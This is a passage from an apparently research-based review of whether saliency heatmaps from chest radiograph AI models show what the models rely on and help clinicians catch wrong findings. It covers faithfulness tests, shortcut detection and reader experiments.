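Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary chest radiograph classifiers went through the protocol as a control. Both classifiers' maps fitted the outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did on every measure, which shows that the measures can detect good localization. One classifier, a DenseNet, also passed a restoring test. Its confidence returned a little faster when patches were restored in the map's order than in random order (area under the curve 0.690 versus 0.666).

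The contrast is smaller than it sounds. One of the two classifiers put only about 21% of its colour inside the outlines, so the 22% ceiling doesn't separate good maps from bad ones. With all layers retrained, MedGemma's best maps also beat shuffled controls on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings. The occlusion correlations are stronger evidence against attention maps, but Sadanandan and Behzadan report none for the classifiers.

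Qiu points out that their criticism therefore doesn't extend to Grad-CAM on ordinary classifiers. Qiu's own occlusion test found that PACE was the least faithful of the three maps compared, even though it had the best overlap under one box rule.

### Models that answer without the image

The problem extends beyond LLaVA-RAD. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One system, a larger MedGemma model that can process images, received the questions without the radiographs. It answered 55.3% correctly, more than two systems that did receive the radiographs. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was present, because it tends to answer yes.

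Every answer from LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, was "yes", regardless of the image. Software could still draw an attention map with a red spot for each answer, and on an image of an enlarged heart the spot might even be in the right place. The map would not show that the answer didn't depend on the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested which systems use the radiograph by swapping it for another patient's and keeping the question the same. Four systems responded to the disease in the image. They changed 48% to 60% of their originally correct answers when the new radiograph had the opposite label, and 18% to 26% when it had the same label. Even these systems kept roughly half of their originally correct answers when the new radiograph made those answers wrong.

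Lotfinia and colleagues then blacked out the region a radiologist had marked as evidence for the finding. For comparison, they blacked out an equal area in a corner and an equal area at a matching position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed.

| System | Marked region hidden | Corner hidden | Matching region hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
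| MedGemma 1.5 | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Hiding the marked region changed more answers than hiding other regions, so location matters to these systems, but most correct answers stayed the same. Puzzlingly, the image-only classifier almost never changed its answer when the marked region was hidden, even though it was the most accurate of the four and followed the swaps best.

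### What hiding a region distorts

Evidence remaining outside the rectangle could explain that row. Pneumonia can affect both lungs, and a large effusion changes the look of the whole lower chest. Two radiologists rated 120 of the marked boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

Two radiologists also read the masked images. With the marked region hidden, one changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct and the other changed 13.3%. When Lotfinia and colleagues counted only boxes that the first radiologist had rated accurate, the figures rose to 62.2% and 24.4%. A low figure doesn't prove that a model is ignoring the images, since nobody would conclude that about the second radiologist.

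Counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. Removing the region may lower a model's confidence in a "yes" answer from 95% to 70% without changing the answer. Consistent with this, the image-only classifier's initial confidence averaged 68.7% for answers that changed and 91.2% for those that didn't.

Other distortions raise the figures, because a model may react to the black rectangle itself. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models in the table answered no whenever they answered at all. The finding was present in every masked case, so the right answer was always yes. A mask that only degraded the image could therefore change a model's answer to no and make it seem that the model had relied on the covered region. Masks elsewhere in the image are meant to measure this effect, but a mirrored mask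 can cover real evidence when the disease affects both lungs.

The mask's fill also matters, since a black rectangle over a pneumothorax could look like more air instead of none. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared two fills on CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest radiographs, by hiding either the radiologists' box or a random region of equal size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the box had a larger effect than hiding the random region, by 0.568 with grey and 0.692 with blur. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. No fill they tried made their negative correlations for attention positive.

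Patch size also affects the result. If a film 35 cm wide is divided into 256 patches, each is about 2 cm across. Hiding one patch can remove a small nodule completely but leaves most of an effusion in view, so the test may show little effect for each of the effusion's patches even though the model relies on them together.

### Editing the finding out

A more realistic way to hide a finding is to repaint the region as healthy tissue. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, did this with an image generator and used the results to select test cases. They asked six vision-language models about findings that experts had marked with boxes, and kept a case only if it met three conditions:

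1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer flipped when the generator removed the finding from inside the box.
3. The answer stayed the same when the generator edited everything outside the box.

In these cases, both the expert's opinion and the model's behaviour show where the map should highlight, so a map that misses the box has missed something the model's output depended on.

With direct yes-or-no answers, only 1,880 of about 37,000 combinations of model and question (5%) met all three conditions. The share ranged from about 1% to 20% and was highest for the medically trained models. On one collection, the small general-purpose model Gemma 3 answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% met all three conditions. Since every question concerned a finding that was present, a tendency to answer yes would explain much of that gap. The conditions also exclude cases where the generator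 left traces of the finding or where the model had good evidence outside the box, so 5% is a low estimate of how often the models used the marked region.

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods on the surviving cases, and none was reliable. Integrated gradients had an average IoU of 13% with the experts' boxes, and patch-by-patch occlusion had 20%. Choosing the best threshold for each model raised both to about 26%. A method that weights attention by gradients had an IoU of 39% on one collection, which is what colouring nearly the whole image would achieve. It covered 99.9% of the marked area with a precision of 39%.

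Their own method, MedFocus, reached 38% on average. It outlines named structures such as the heart and each lung, blacks out the box around each one, and reports the structure whose removal most lowers the probability of the answer. Plain occlusion probably did worse partly because it hid squares of 8 by 8 pixels, which usually leave most of a finding visible. MedFocus also has an advantage because the benchmark selects cases by changing whole regions. MedFocus can't point to anything smaller than its named structures, and its IoU on VinDr-CXR was only 15%.

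Xiong and colleagues excluded every wrong answer from this benchmark, because an expert's box can't serve as the reference for evidence that misled a model. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show how well the maps work when the model is wrong, which is when a radiologist most needs them.

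## Whether a heatmap can reveal a wrong finding

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations such as heatmaps can't assure a radiologist that an AI finding is right for a particular patient. A heatmap marks a region, and any region of a chest radiograph contains several things. Colour over the lower left lung could mean that the model responded to a nodule, the rib that crosses it, the edge of the heart or the grain of the image. The radiologist has to guess which of these mattered, and will probably guess the nodule because that is what a radiologist would have used.

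*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ghassemi and colleagues limit this objection to explanations for single patients and accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model in general. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) draws a second point from the same critics, that explaining how a model reached an output does not show that the output is true. If a model mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule, a perfectly faithful heatmap accurately shows what led the model to the wrong finding.

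### Replies to the objection

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images, which means they accept it for radiology. In a health record, each input has a plain meaning, so a clinician who learns that a prediction was based on body mass index and glucose can judge whether that makes sense. A pixel has no such meaning. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place.

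They also argue that a map is only one piece of information among several, and that physicians already weigh conflicting results, such as a CT scan that suggests an infectious mass and blood tests that show no sign of infection. That is true, but by the odds formula a map deserves weight only if it tends to differ between right and wrong flags.

Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts also give reasons that don't match the process behind their judgements, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. They see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. One reason is that a radiologist can question a colleague further. Another comes from an example in their own paper, in which a manager rejects a proposal and cites the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. The budget may be a good reason to refuse, but the manager would still refuse if there were enough money.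 Similarly, a heatmap may highlight a nodule even though the model relied on something else, in which case the model would still flag the image if the nodule were gone.

Their paper also cites evidence that explanations help people predict how a model's output will change when its input changes, and an experiment in which saliency masks improved accuracy on lung lesions by 4.7 percentage points. The first finding looks doubtful for images, since Bilodeau and colleagues found that attributions predicted such changes in small images hardly better than guessing. The experiment is more relevant, though only tests with readers can show how far its result extends.

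The case for maps as an auditing tool is stronger. An auditor can look at hundreds of maps, search for a pattern and test it, without deciding about any one patient. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for assessing explainability features in medical imaging, lists easier debugging, monitoring and auditing among the benefits of explainable systems. Cinà and colleagues claim that developers discard the vast majority of models before the test phase because explanations show them to be clinically implausible, but they give no figures. They also suggest that clinicians could report odd maps they notice in daily work, and that these reports together would help check the model.

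Neither side of this debate thinks heatmaps are enough on their own. A review of cancer imaging, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, warns that many explanation methods may introduce "additional layers of interpretive uncertainty" where people had hoped they would restore confidence. For an auditor, the first uncertainty is what a misplaced heatmap means.

### A faulty model or a faulty map

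Saporta and colleagues' work on CheXlocalize raises four possible combinations, because the model can be good or bad and so can the saliency method.

| | Method describes the model correctly | Method describes the model wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model relies on the finding | Colour on the finding | Colour anywhere, so a good model can look bad |
| Model relies on something else | Colour away from the finding | Colour anywhere, so a bad model can look good |

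A badly placed map can come from any cell except the top left. Suppose the colour lies away from the finding on 320 of 1,000 correct flags. This would happen if the saliency method were perfect and the model had relied on the wrong evidence 320 times, or if the model had always used the right evidence and the method had misplaced 320 maps. The maps would look the same in both cases, but the hospital should replace the model in the first case, and keep the model but switch off the maps in the second.

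A radiologist with a finished overlay usually can't cover the finding and rerun the model to find out which it was.

A well-placed map is also ambiguous, because it can come from the bottom right cell. Even in the top left cell, the flag can be wrong, because a model can search for nodules exactly as its developers intended and still flag a scar as one.

### Shortcuts that maps exposed

Heatmaps have their best record with flawed models. Zech and colleagues used them to find that the metal token and the image corners identified the hospital. In a post on the same work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech describes a map that showed the network using the left/right marker when it scored an enlarged heart. The marker is a clue to the type of scanner, which matters because staff often use portable machines for patients too ill to be moved.

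*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports that COVID-19 classifiers relied on features such as text markers and image borders. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* cites work in which saliency maps showed models using the word or symbol for a portable machine to predict bad outcomes. It concludes that saliency mapping is better at showing when a model focuses on the wrong thing than at explaining the model.

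That seems right, and it fits the objection of Ghassemi and colleagues. A lung contains so much that colour over it is ambiguous, but colour over a metal token in the corner is much less ambiguous, because nothing else is there and no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from a token. These shortcuts were also compact and visible, and the researchers had reason to suspect something like them. Zech and colleagues also had separate evidence, because their pneumonia network did worse at a third hospital.

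### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A radiologist usually has no such suspicion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what maps reveal in that situation. (Adebayo also led the work on scrambled weights.) They built models with known flaws, using radiographs of hands and knees and photographs of dogs:

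1. They added a signal to every training image of one class. For example, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the hand radiographs of children before puberty.
2. They trained a network to predict the class, which for the hands was one of five age groups.
3. They added the signal to new images of other classes. If the network switched to the tagged class more than 85% of the time, they counted it as flawed. If it switched less than 10% of the time, for every signal they tested, they counted it as normal.
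4. They compared the maps of flawed and normal networks, with and without the signal in the image.

The table gives the SSIM scores for the tag on hand radiographs. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed model on a tagged image, against an ideal map that colours only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
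| Normal model on a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed model against normal model, on an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row is good news for auditors. If the tag is in the image and the model relies on it, the map colours the tag. But the second row is not much lower, so the maps also tended to colour the tag when the model ignored it. An auditor who trusted them would have rejected a sound model. (Some of the similarity in both rows may come from large blank areas, which match easily.)

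The third row concerns a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail to reveal the flaw. The numbers only partly support this, because for three of the four methods the maps of the two models were not very similar. But the user can't make that comparison, because a hospital has only one model and no normal version of it. Separately trained networks can also give different maps even when neither has a flaw.

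They also blurred the background of images in one class, and every method performed poorly on this signal even when the researchers knew about it. Unlike a tag, which is a recognisable object in one spot, blur covers a wide area, and colour over that area doesn't look like anything in particular.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, then judged a dog-breed classifier. They rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating of the flawed model was 4 without explanations. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3 but did not lead people to reject the model, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible false signals. The median was 2 only among people who had received the warning and used TCAV. This method measures how much a named concept, such as "tag", affects the output,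 but someone has to think of the concept first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods on this task and finds that some may be effective even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. Both results could hold, because maps may contain traces of a flaw that a statistical comparison can detect but a person looking at one map would miss.

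### When a better map doesn't mean a better model

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) set out to confirm that models with better-placed heatmap colour perform better on data from elsewhere. This would be expected if misplaced colour is a sign that a model will fail on such data.

In the first test, a network had to tell whether an artificial image contained one cross or two. The position of a small box in a bottom corner gave away the answer during training, but the validation images reversed that position. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and scored an AUROC of 0 on the validation images, which means it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images the wrong way round. Several training methods that used outlines of the crosses moved the heatmap colour away from the box, and in this test those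 networks did better, as expected.

One network was an exception. The researchers had scrambled everything outside the crosses during its training, so it could not learn what the box meant. It performed well on the reversed images, yet its integrated gradients maps still highlighted the box. A reader would have taken the highlighting as proof of a shortcut that the network did not use.

Viviano and colleagues then used medical images in which a disease was correlated with a particular hospital or view of the patient, and changed that correlation between training and testing. Training with experts' outlines again helped the networks cope with the change, but this time how well the heatmap's colour matched the outlines was not strongly related to how well a network performed. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image.

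Heatmaps can show only location, which is a serious problem when a misleading clue lies in the lungs themselves. A hospital's scanner may leave distinctive contrast or noise across the whole film, including the lungs, and Zech and colleagues found clues to the hospital in most regions. If a network used the scanner's noise in the lungs to guess at pneumonia, its heatmap would highlight the lungs, and a radiologist would have no reason to object.

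### Testing single flags at three sites

A model that uses no shortcut still makes mistakes about individual patients, which a radiologist has to catch. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help catch these mistakes. They applied their DenseNet and their transformer, both trained on NIH images, to 25,554 radiographs from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each finding on each radiograph as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model.

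To measure plausibility without asking a person to grade every map, they used a score called anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of the map's colour that lies on the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers.

Enrichment is the share of the heatmap's colour that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers half the image and holds 80% of the colour, the enrichment is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. An evenly coloured image has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the area makes results comparable between hospitals, because some frame the chest more tightly than others. Software outlined the chest by tracing around the lungs and heart, then extending the outline at the bottom to include the corners where fluid collects. On average, the outline contained at least 96% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal.

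The score is coarse. Colour along a chest tube counts as colour on the chest, although a radiologist would find it suspicious. A finer summary of the maps might do better, but Chapagai and colleagues tested no other summary for this purpose.

The hottest point on each heatmap was checked against radiologists' outlines. At Stanford, the DenseNet had a hit rate of 0.575, compared with 0.888 for radiologists, and the transformer did even worse, at 0.381. Hit rates varied greatly by finding. The DenseNet's hottest point fell within the outlined region for 96% of enlarged hearts at NIH, but for only 5% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) in Hanoi.

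The main question was whether correct flags have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct flags from wrong ones. The confidence rows use the distance between the model's score and its threshold, measured in log odds.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
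| Transformer, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer, confidence | 0.660 | 0.65 to 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.69 |

The plausibility of the map was almost useless for telling right flags from wrong ones, both at the hospital where the models were trained and at Stanford. It did clearly better than guessing only for the DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there confidence worked better.

A weak signal can still be useful if it adds new information, so Chapagai and colleagues tested whether enrichment improved an error detector. The detector used the model's confidence and how much its score changed when they mirrored the radiograph. They fitted it on NIH patients, with and without enrichment, and compared the two versions on other patients. For flags, adding enrichment changed the AUROC by between −0.023 and +0.005, depending on the model and site. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more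 than 0.011 in every case.

### Why a wrong flag gets a plausible map

A model flags a finding when the evidence for it is strong, and in a network that averages over the image, the heatmap shows where that same evidence is. Rib ends, vessels and scars that resemble nodules are also in the chest, so a heatmap that highlights one of them looks like a heatmap of a real nodule.

The typical enrichment of the DenseNet's maps was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both right and wrong flags. Fewer than 3% of its flags scored below 1. A rule that rejected flags with most of their colour off the chest would have rejected almost none of them.

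The transformer needs a separate argument because its score isn't a sum over image locations. Its Grad-CAM maps were almost evenly coloured, so they may just have been bad maps. But LIME and SHAP, which agreed with each other fairly well on this model, also performed near chance, between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

Maps carried more information about missed findings. When the DenseNet failed to flag a real finding, the evidence for it was more concentrated on the chest than when there was nothing to find. In Hanoi, a missed finding had the higher enrichment in about 78% of pairs. These were near misses, with strong evidence that fell just short of the threshold, and the model's confidence already showed that. But when the researchers refitted the detector on local cases, enrichment added a little for missed findings, at most 0.052.

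### A relation that reversed between hospitals

For the DenseNet, the link between plausibility and correctness reversed between NIH and Hanoi. At NIH, among flags of equal confidence, those with more colour on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat a plausible map as evidence that the flag was wrong. In Hanoi, flags with more colour on the chest were more likely to be right. The detector still applied the rule it had learned at NIH, and it did worse than the version without maps. LIME and SHAP shifted in the same direction as Grad-CAM, so the reversal was not specific to one method.

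The link between enrichment and correct flags probably varies between hospitals largely because of the mix of findings. Suppose maps for enlarged hearts always have high enrichment and maps for pleural thickening always have low enrichment. High enrichment will then go with right flags at a hospital where most heart flags are right and most thickening flags are wrong, and with wrong flags at a hospital where the opposite holds, even with no change in the maps.

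A radiologist already knows which finding the software has flagged, so the more useful comparison is within one finding. In that comparison, the DenseNet's median AUROC was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Of the 20 combinations of finding and site that had enough cases for the DenseNet, enrichment did better than chance in only 3 and confidence in 14. For the transformer, enrichment did better than chance in none of 23 combinations and confidence in 18. The groups were small, so some real effects may have gone undetected, but there is little sign that a nodule flag is more likely to be correct when its map looks plausible.

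Errors in the NIH labels, which came from written reports, may also have contributed. Some "false" flags at NIH were probably real findings that the labels missed, so their maps would look like those of other correct flags. This would push the NIH figures towards chance or below. Label errors of this kind can't explain the low figure within findings in Hanoi, where five radiologists agreed on the labels.

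The maps did differ between hospitals. For the DenseNet, colour was less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at NIH for five of the six findings compared. For the transformer, overall enrichment went up instead. This gives some support to monitoring maps in bulk, since a hospital could notice that something about its images had changed, though it couldn't tell from the maps whether the flags had become less reliable.

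### Confidence as the rival signal

The model already computes its confidence, and products such as Lunit's already display a score. To compare confidence with the maps, Chapagai and colleagues kept the half of the DenseNet's flags with either the highest confidence or the highest enrichment. Their counts also give the factor in the odds formula, if "plausible" flags are the half they kept.

| Site and rule for choosing | Right flags kept | Wrong flags kept | Odds multiplied by |
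| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH, highest enrichment | 48% | 51% | 0.95 |
| Hanoi, highest enrichment | 57% | 44% | 1.3 |
| Hanoi, highest confidence | 67% | 37% | 1.8 |

At NIH, choosing by heatmap was slightly worse than chance. In Hanoi, choosing by confidence lowered the share of wrong flags from 56.6% to 42.1%, but it also discarded a third of the right ones. Confidence is therefore a modest signal that can help decide which flags deserve a closer look, but not which to ignore. It also doesn't correct a threshold that no longer fits, like the one that missed nearly all the edema at Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals use their labelled cases to reset thresholds and confidence scores before they try to calibrate any check based on heatmaps.

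The paper includes no experiment with readers. A radiologist has the film as well as the heatmap, so a coloured patch might prompt them to look again and reject the AI's finding based on what they see there. But the heatmap could also make a wrong finding more persuasive, and the randomised study of clinicians that the paper cites found that explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model.

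## Reader experiments on chest and bone radiographs

An experiment with readers can show whether heatmaps more often expose wrong findings or make them more convincing only if it varies both whether the reader sees a mark and whether the AI's advice is right.

Suppose that readers without marks accept 80% of correct flags and 40% of wrong ones. With one design of mark, A, they accept 90% and 60%, because the colour makes every flag more convincing. With another, B, they accept 90% and 20%. By the odds formula from the first section, a reader's acceptance multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by 2 without a mark, by 1.5 with design A and by 4.5 with design B. Design A makes readers worse at checking flags, but an experiment that used only correct flags would show the same gain in acceptance, 10 percentage points, for both designs.

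Many reader studies also introduce the AI's advice and its heatmap together. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), six intensive care doctors judged each radiograph unaided, then immediately judged it again with the software's heatmap. A changed answer could come from the AI's result, the heatmap or the second look. To isolate the heatmap's effect, a study must give some readers the same advice without the heatmap.

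In several experiments, radiologists drew the marks by hand. This gives the researchers control, but the marks are better than those most saliency methods produce.

### Arrows on advice that was always right

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested hand-drawn arrows on 223 physicians in the United States and Canada, 106 of them radiologists and 117 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician reviewed eight chest radiographs with written findings and a proposed diagnosis. Four, chosen at random, also had arrows pointing to the abnormality. The researchers told about half of the physicians that the advice came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

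Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists. The 3.4-point gain among radiologists was not statistically significant. Non-radiologists who had arrows and believed the advice came from an AI reached 86.8% accuracy, about the same as radiologists who had no arrows and believed it came from a colleague (88.0%). Radiologists had little room to improve on most of the films, and arrows seemed to help them more on the hardest one.

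All the advice was correct, however, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with it. Design A would therefore have passed this test as easily as design B. The researchers left out wrong advice on purpose, because one obvious mistake among eight cases might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser. They expected that wrong advice would have misled many participants, as it had in an earlier experiment with the same cases.

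The result is still useful for one purpose. If an AI is right and a doctor has little training in reading radiographs, an arrow helps the doctor see what the AI has found. (The analysis covers only six films. One of the other two was normal, so there was nothing to point at, and a technical fault removed the arrows from the other.)

### Boxes against example images

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other US institutions ran an experiment of about the same size that included wrong advice. They analysed answers from 220 physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training, with a median of three years in practice. The researchers told the physicians that they were using an AI called ChestAId that performed about as well as experts. ChestAId did not exist, and radiologists had prepared all the advice.

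Each physician went through eight chest radiographs in these steps:

1. Read a short note on the patient and open the radiograph in a full image viewer.
2. See ChestAId's findings, its stated confidence (between 65% and 94%) and an explanation.
3. Accept the advice, modify it or reject it, and give a final diagnosis.

Every physician received correct advice on six radiographs and wrong advice on two. As an explanation, one group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw another patient's radiograph, typical of the proposed diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Three radiologists made both kinds of explanation.

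| Advice | Right diagnoses with boxes | Right diagnoses with an example image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

When the advice was correct, boxes led to clearly better diagnoses than example images. When it was wrong, about three quarters of diagnoses were wrong in both groups, and the small difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Whether the advice was correct affected the diagnoses far more than the type of explanation did. For a patient with a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone, all 75 physicians who received the correct diagnosis with a box got it right, compared with only 3 of the 23 who received a box with the wrong diagnosis of a pleural plaque (a thickened patch on the lining of the lung).

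The comparison under wrong advice is too small to show whether boxes make errors harder to catch. If one treats every diagnosis as independent, the counts are compatible with anything from boxes lowering accuracy by about 11 percentage points to raising it by about 6. Physicians with boxes did worse than those with example images on four of the eight films and better on the other four. When ChestAId reported pneumonia on a normal film, 6 of 28 physicians with a box recognised that the film was normal, compared with 11 of 28 with an example image. When it reported a lung nodule on a film that instead showed a rib fracture, 6 of 27 were right with a box, compared with 2 of 31 with an example image.

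Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better than advice alone. The 7.5-percentage-point gap when the advice was correct could mean that boxes helped or that example images did harm. For instance, a physician might doubt a correct diagnosis because the patient's film doesn't look like the typical one.

### Quick agreement

The same researchers proposed a measure of "simple trust", which they describe as "reliance without verification". The score is the degree to which the physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice, divided by the number of seconds spent on the advice. A physician who adopts the advice after 10 seconds therefore scores twice as high as one who adopts it after 20. Rejecting the advice gives a negative score, and a slow decision either way gives a score near zero.

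Compared with example images, boxes raised this score by 1.37 when the advice was right and by 1.32 when it was wrong. Physicians with boxes also agreed faster in both cases, as one would expect if boxes made advice more convincing but no easier to test.

But speed is an imperfect sign that a physician skipped verification. A box shows the physician where to look, so quick agreement with right advice may follow a quick but adequate check. An example image and its text also take time to study. Physicians spent about 23 seconds on advice with an example and about 19 seconds on advice with a box. When the advice was wrong, the two groups made errors about equally often, so much of the difference in their scores in those cases probably comes from those four seconds. The finding is a reason for concern about boxes, but it is weaker evidence that they cause more errors.

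When ChestAId's advice was correct, the benefit of boxes also depended on its stated confidence. Non-radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only when confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was lower. This is hard to interpret because the researchers also varied the boxes, drawing tighter ones for high confidence and looser ones for low confidence.

The physicians did not seem to notice the influence. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Asking radiologists whether a mark helps them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

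### A box that appeared only on abnormal results

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, compared the same AI advice with and without a box. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided for each whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly guessed the purpose of the experiment, leaving five in the analysis.

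The AI was again a sham. It labelled each of the 90 films "normal" or "abnormal" and was wrong on 12 (13%), calling eight films without cancer "abnormal" and four films with cancer "normal". The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In two of the others they saw only the AI's result, and the researchers told them either that it would be kept in the patient's file or that it would not. In the last session the result would be kept, and "abnormal" results came with a box around the suspicious region.

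| Session | Healthy patients sent for CT after a wrong "abnormal" | Cancers missed after a wrong "normal" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI without box, result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI without box, result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI with box, result kept | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The first row shows how the radiologists did on the same films without AI. The AI's wrong results clearly made them less accurate. They missed almost none of the four cancers without AI, but they missed between a fifth and a third when the AI wrongly reported "normal".

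The second column gives little support to Bernstein and colleagues' conclusion that a box reduces this harm. Radiologists shown a box around healthy lung could have inspected the spot and dismissed it, but they still sent four out of five of these patients for CT. The improvement from 86.0% to 80.5% was about two decisions out of 40 and was not statistically significant.

The drop in missed cancers, from 33.0% to 20.7%, was significant, but the box can't have caused it by showing where to look, because the AI had reported these four films as normal and they had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for films without one. Practice could also explain the drop, since the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the films for the fourth time and had more experience of disagreeing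 with an AI. The drop also amounts to only two or three decisions out of 20.

When the AI correctly identified a cancer, boxes helped radiologists, who recommended CT more often with a box than without one. This is consistent with the gain from arrows. Whether the AI's result was kept in the file affected false alarms about as much as whether a box was shown. Radiologists were significantly more likely to accept an incorrect "abnormal" result if their disagreement would be recorded.

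### Heatmaps from a deliberately biased model

All of these marks came from people, but University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the randomised study that Chapagai and colleagues cite, which used heatmaps from models, including one built to be wrong for a visible reason. US regulators had encouraged developers to make a model's logic open to review, and the researchers wanted to know whether clinicians who could see that logic would recognise a bad model.

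The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, not radiologists. Each reviewed the history, examination, laboratory results and chest radiograph of patients with acute respiratory failure, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term damage to the airways and lungs) was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a biased one. About half of the participants got a heatmap with each prediction.

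One of the biased models gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. In one published example, the colour covers the collarbones and spine, with almost none over the lungs. A reader who uses heatmaps properly as a check should reject a pneumonia finding with such a map.

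Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost because of the biased model, and even that gain could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2 points, which would be more than half of the lost accuracy.

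This result is discouraging because most of the harm remained even under such favourable conditions. Here the map showed why the model was wrong, whereas wrong flags in the data of Chapagai and colleagues nearly always had plausible maps.

One explanation is that the clinicians did not understand the display. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. To reject the finding, a clinician must know that colour marks the model's evidence, notice that the colour lies on bone, and conclude that bone has no bearing on pneumonia. Radiologists would probably do this more often because they read radiographs all day. That would need testing, since a plausible box or the label "abnormal" alone misled radiologists in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues.

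### Grad-CAM with right and wrong advice

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, ran an experiment that has nearly all the parts a test of heatmaps needs: real Grad-CAM maps, wrong advice and a condition without any explanation. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest radiographs, mostly without being specialists. Each judged 80 radiographs, 20 in each of four conditions:

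- the AI's finding alone
- the finding with a Grad-CAM map
- the finding with a written explanation, such as a sentence about the location and severity of a shadow
- the finding with both

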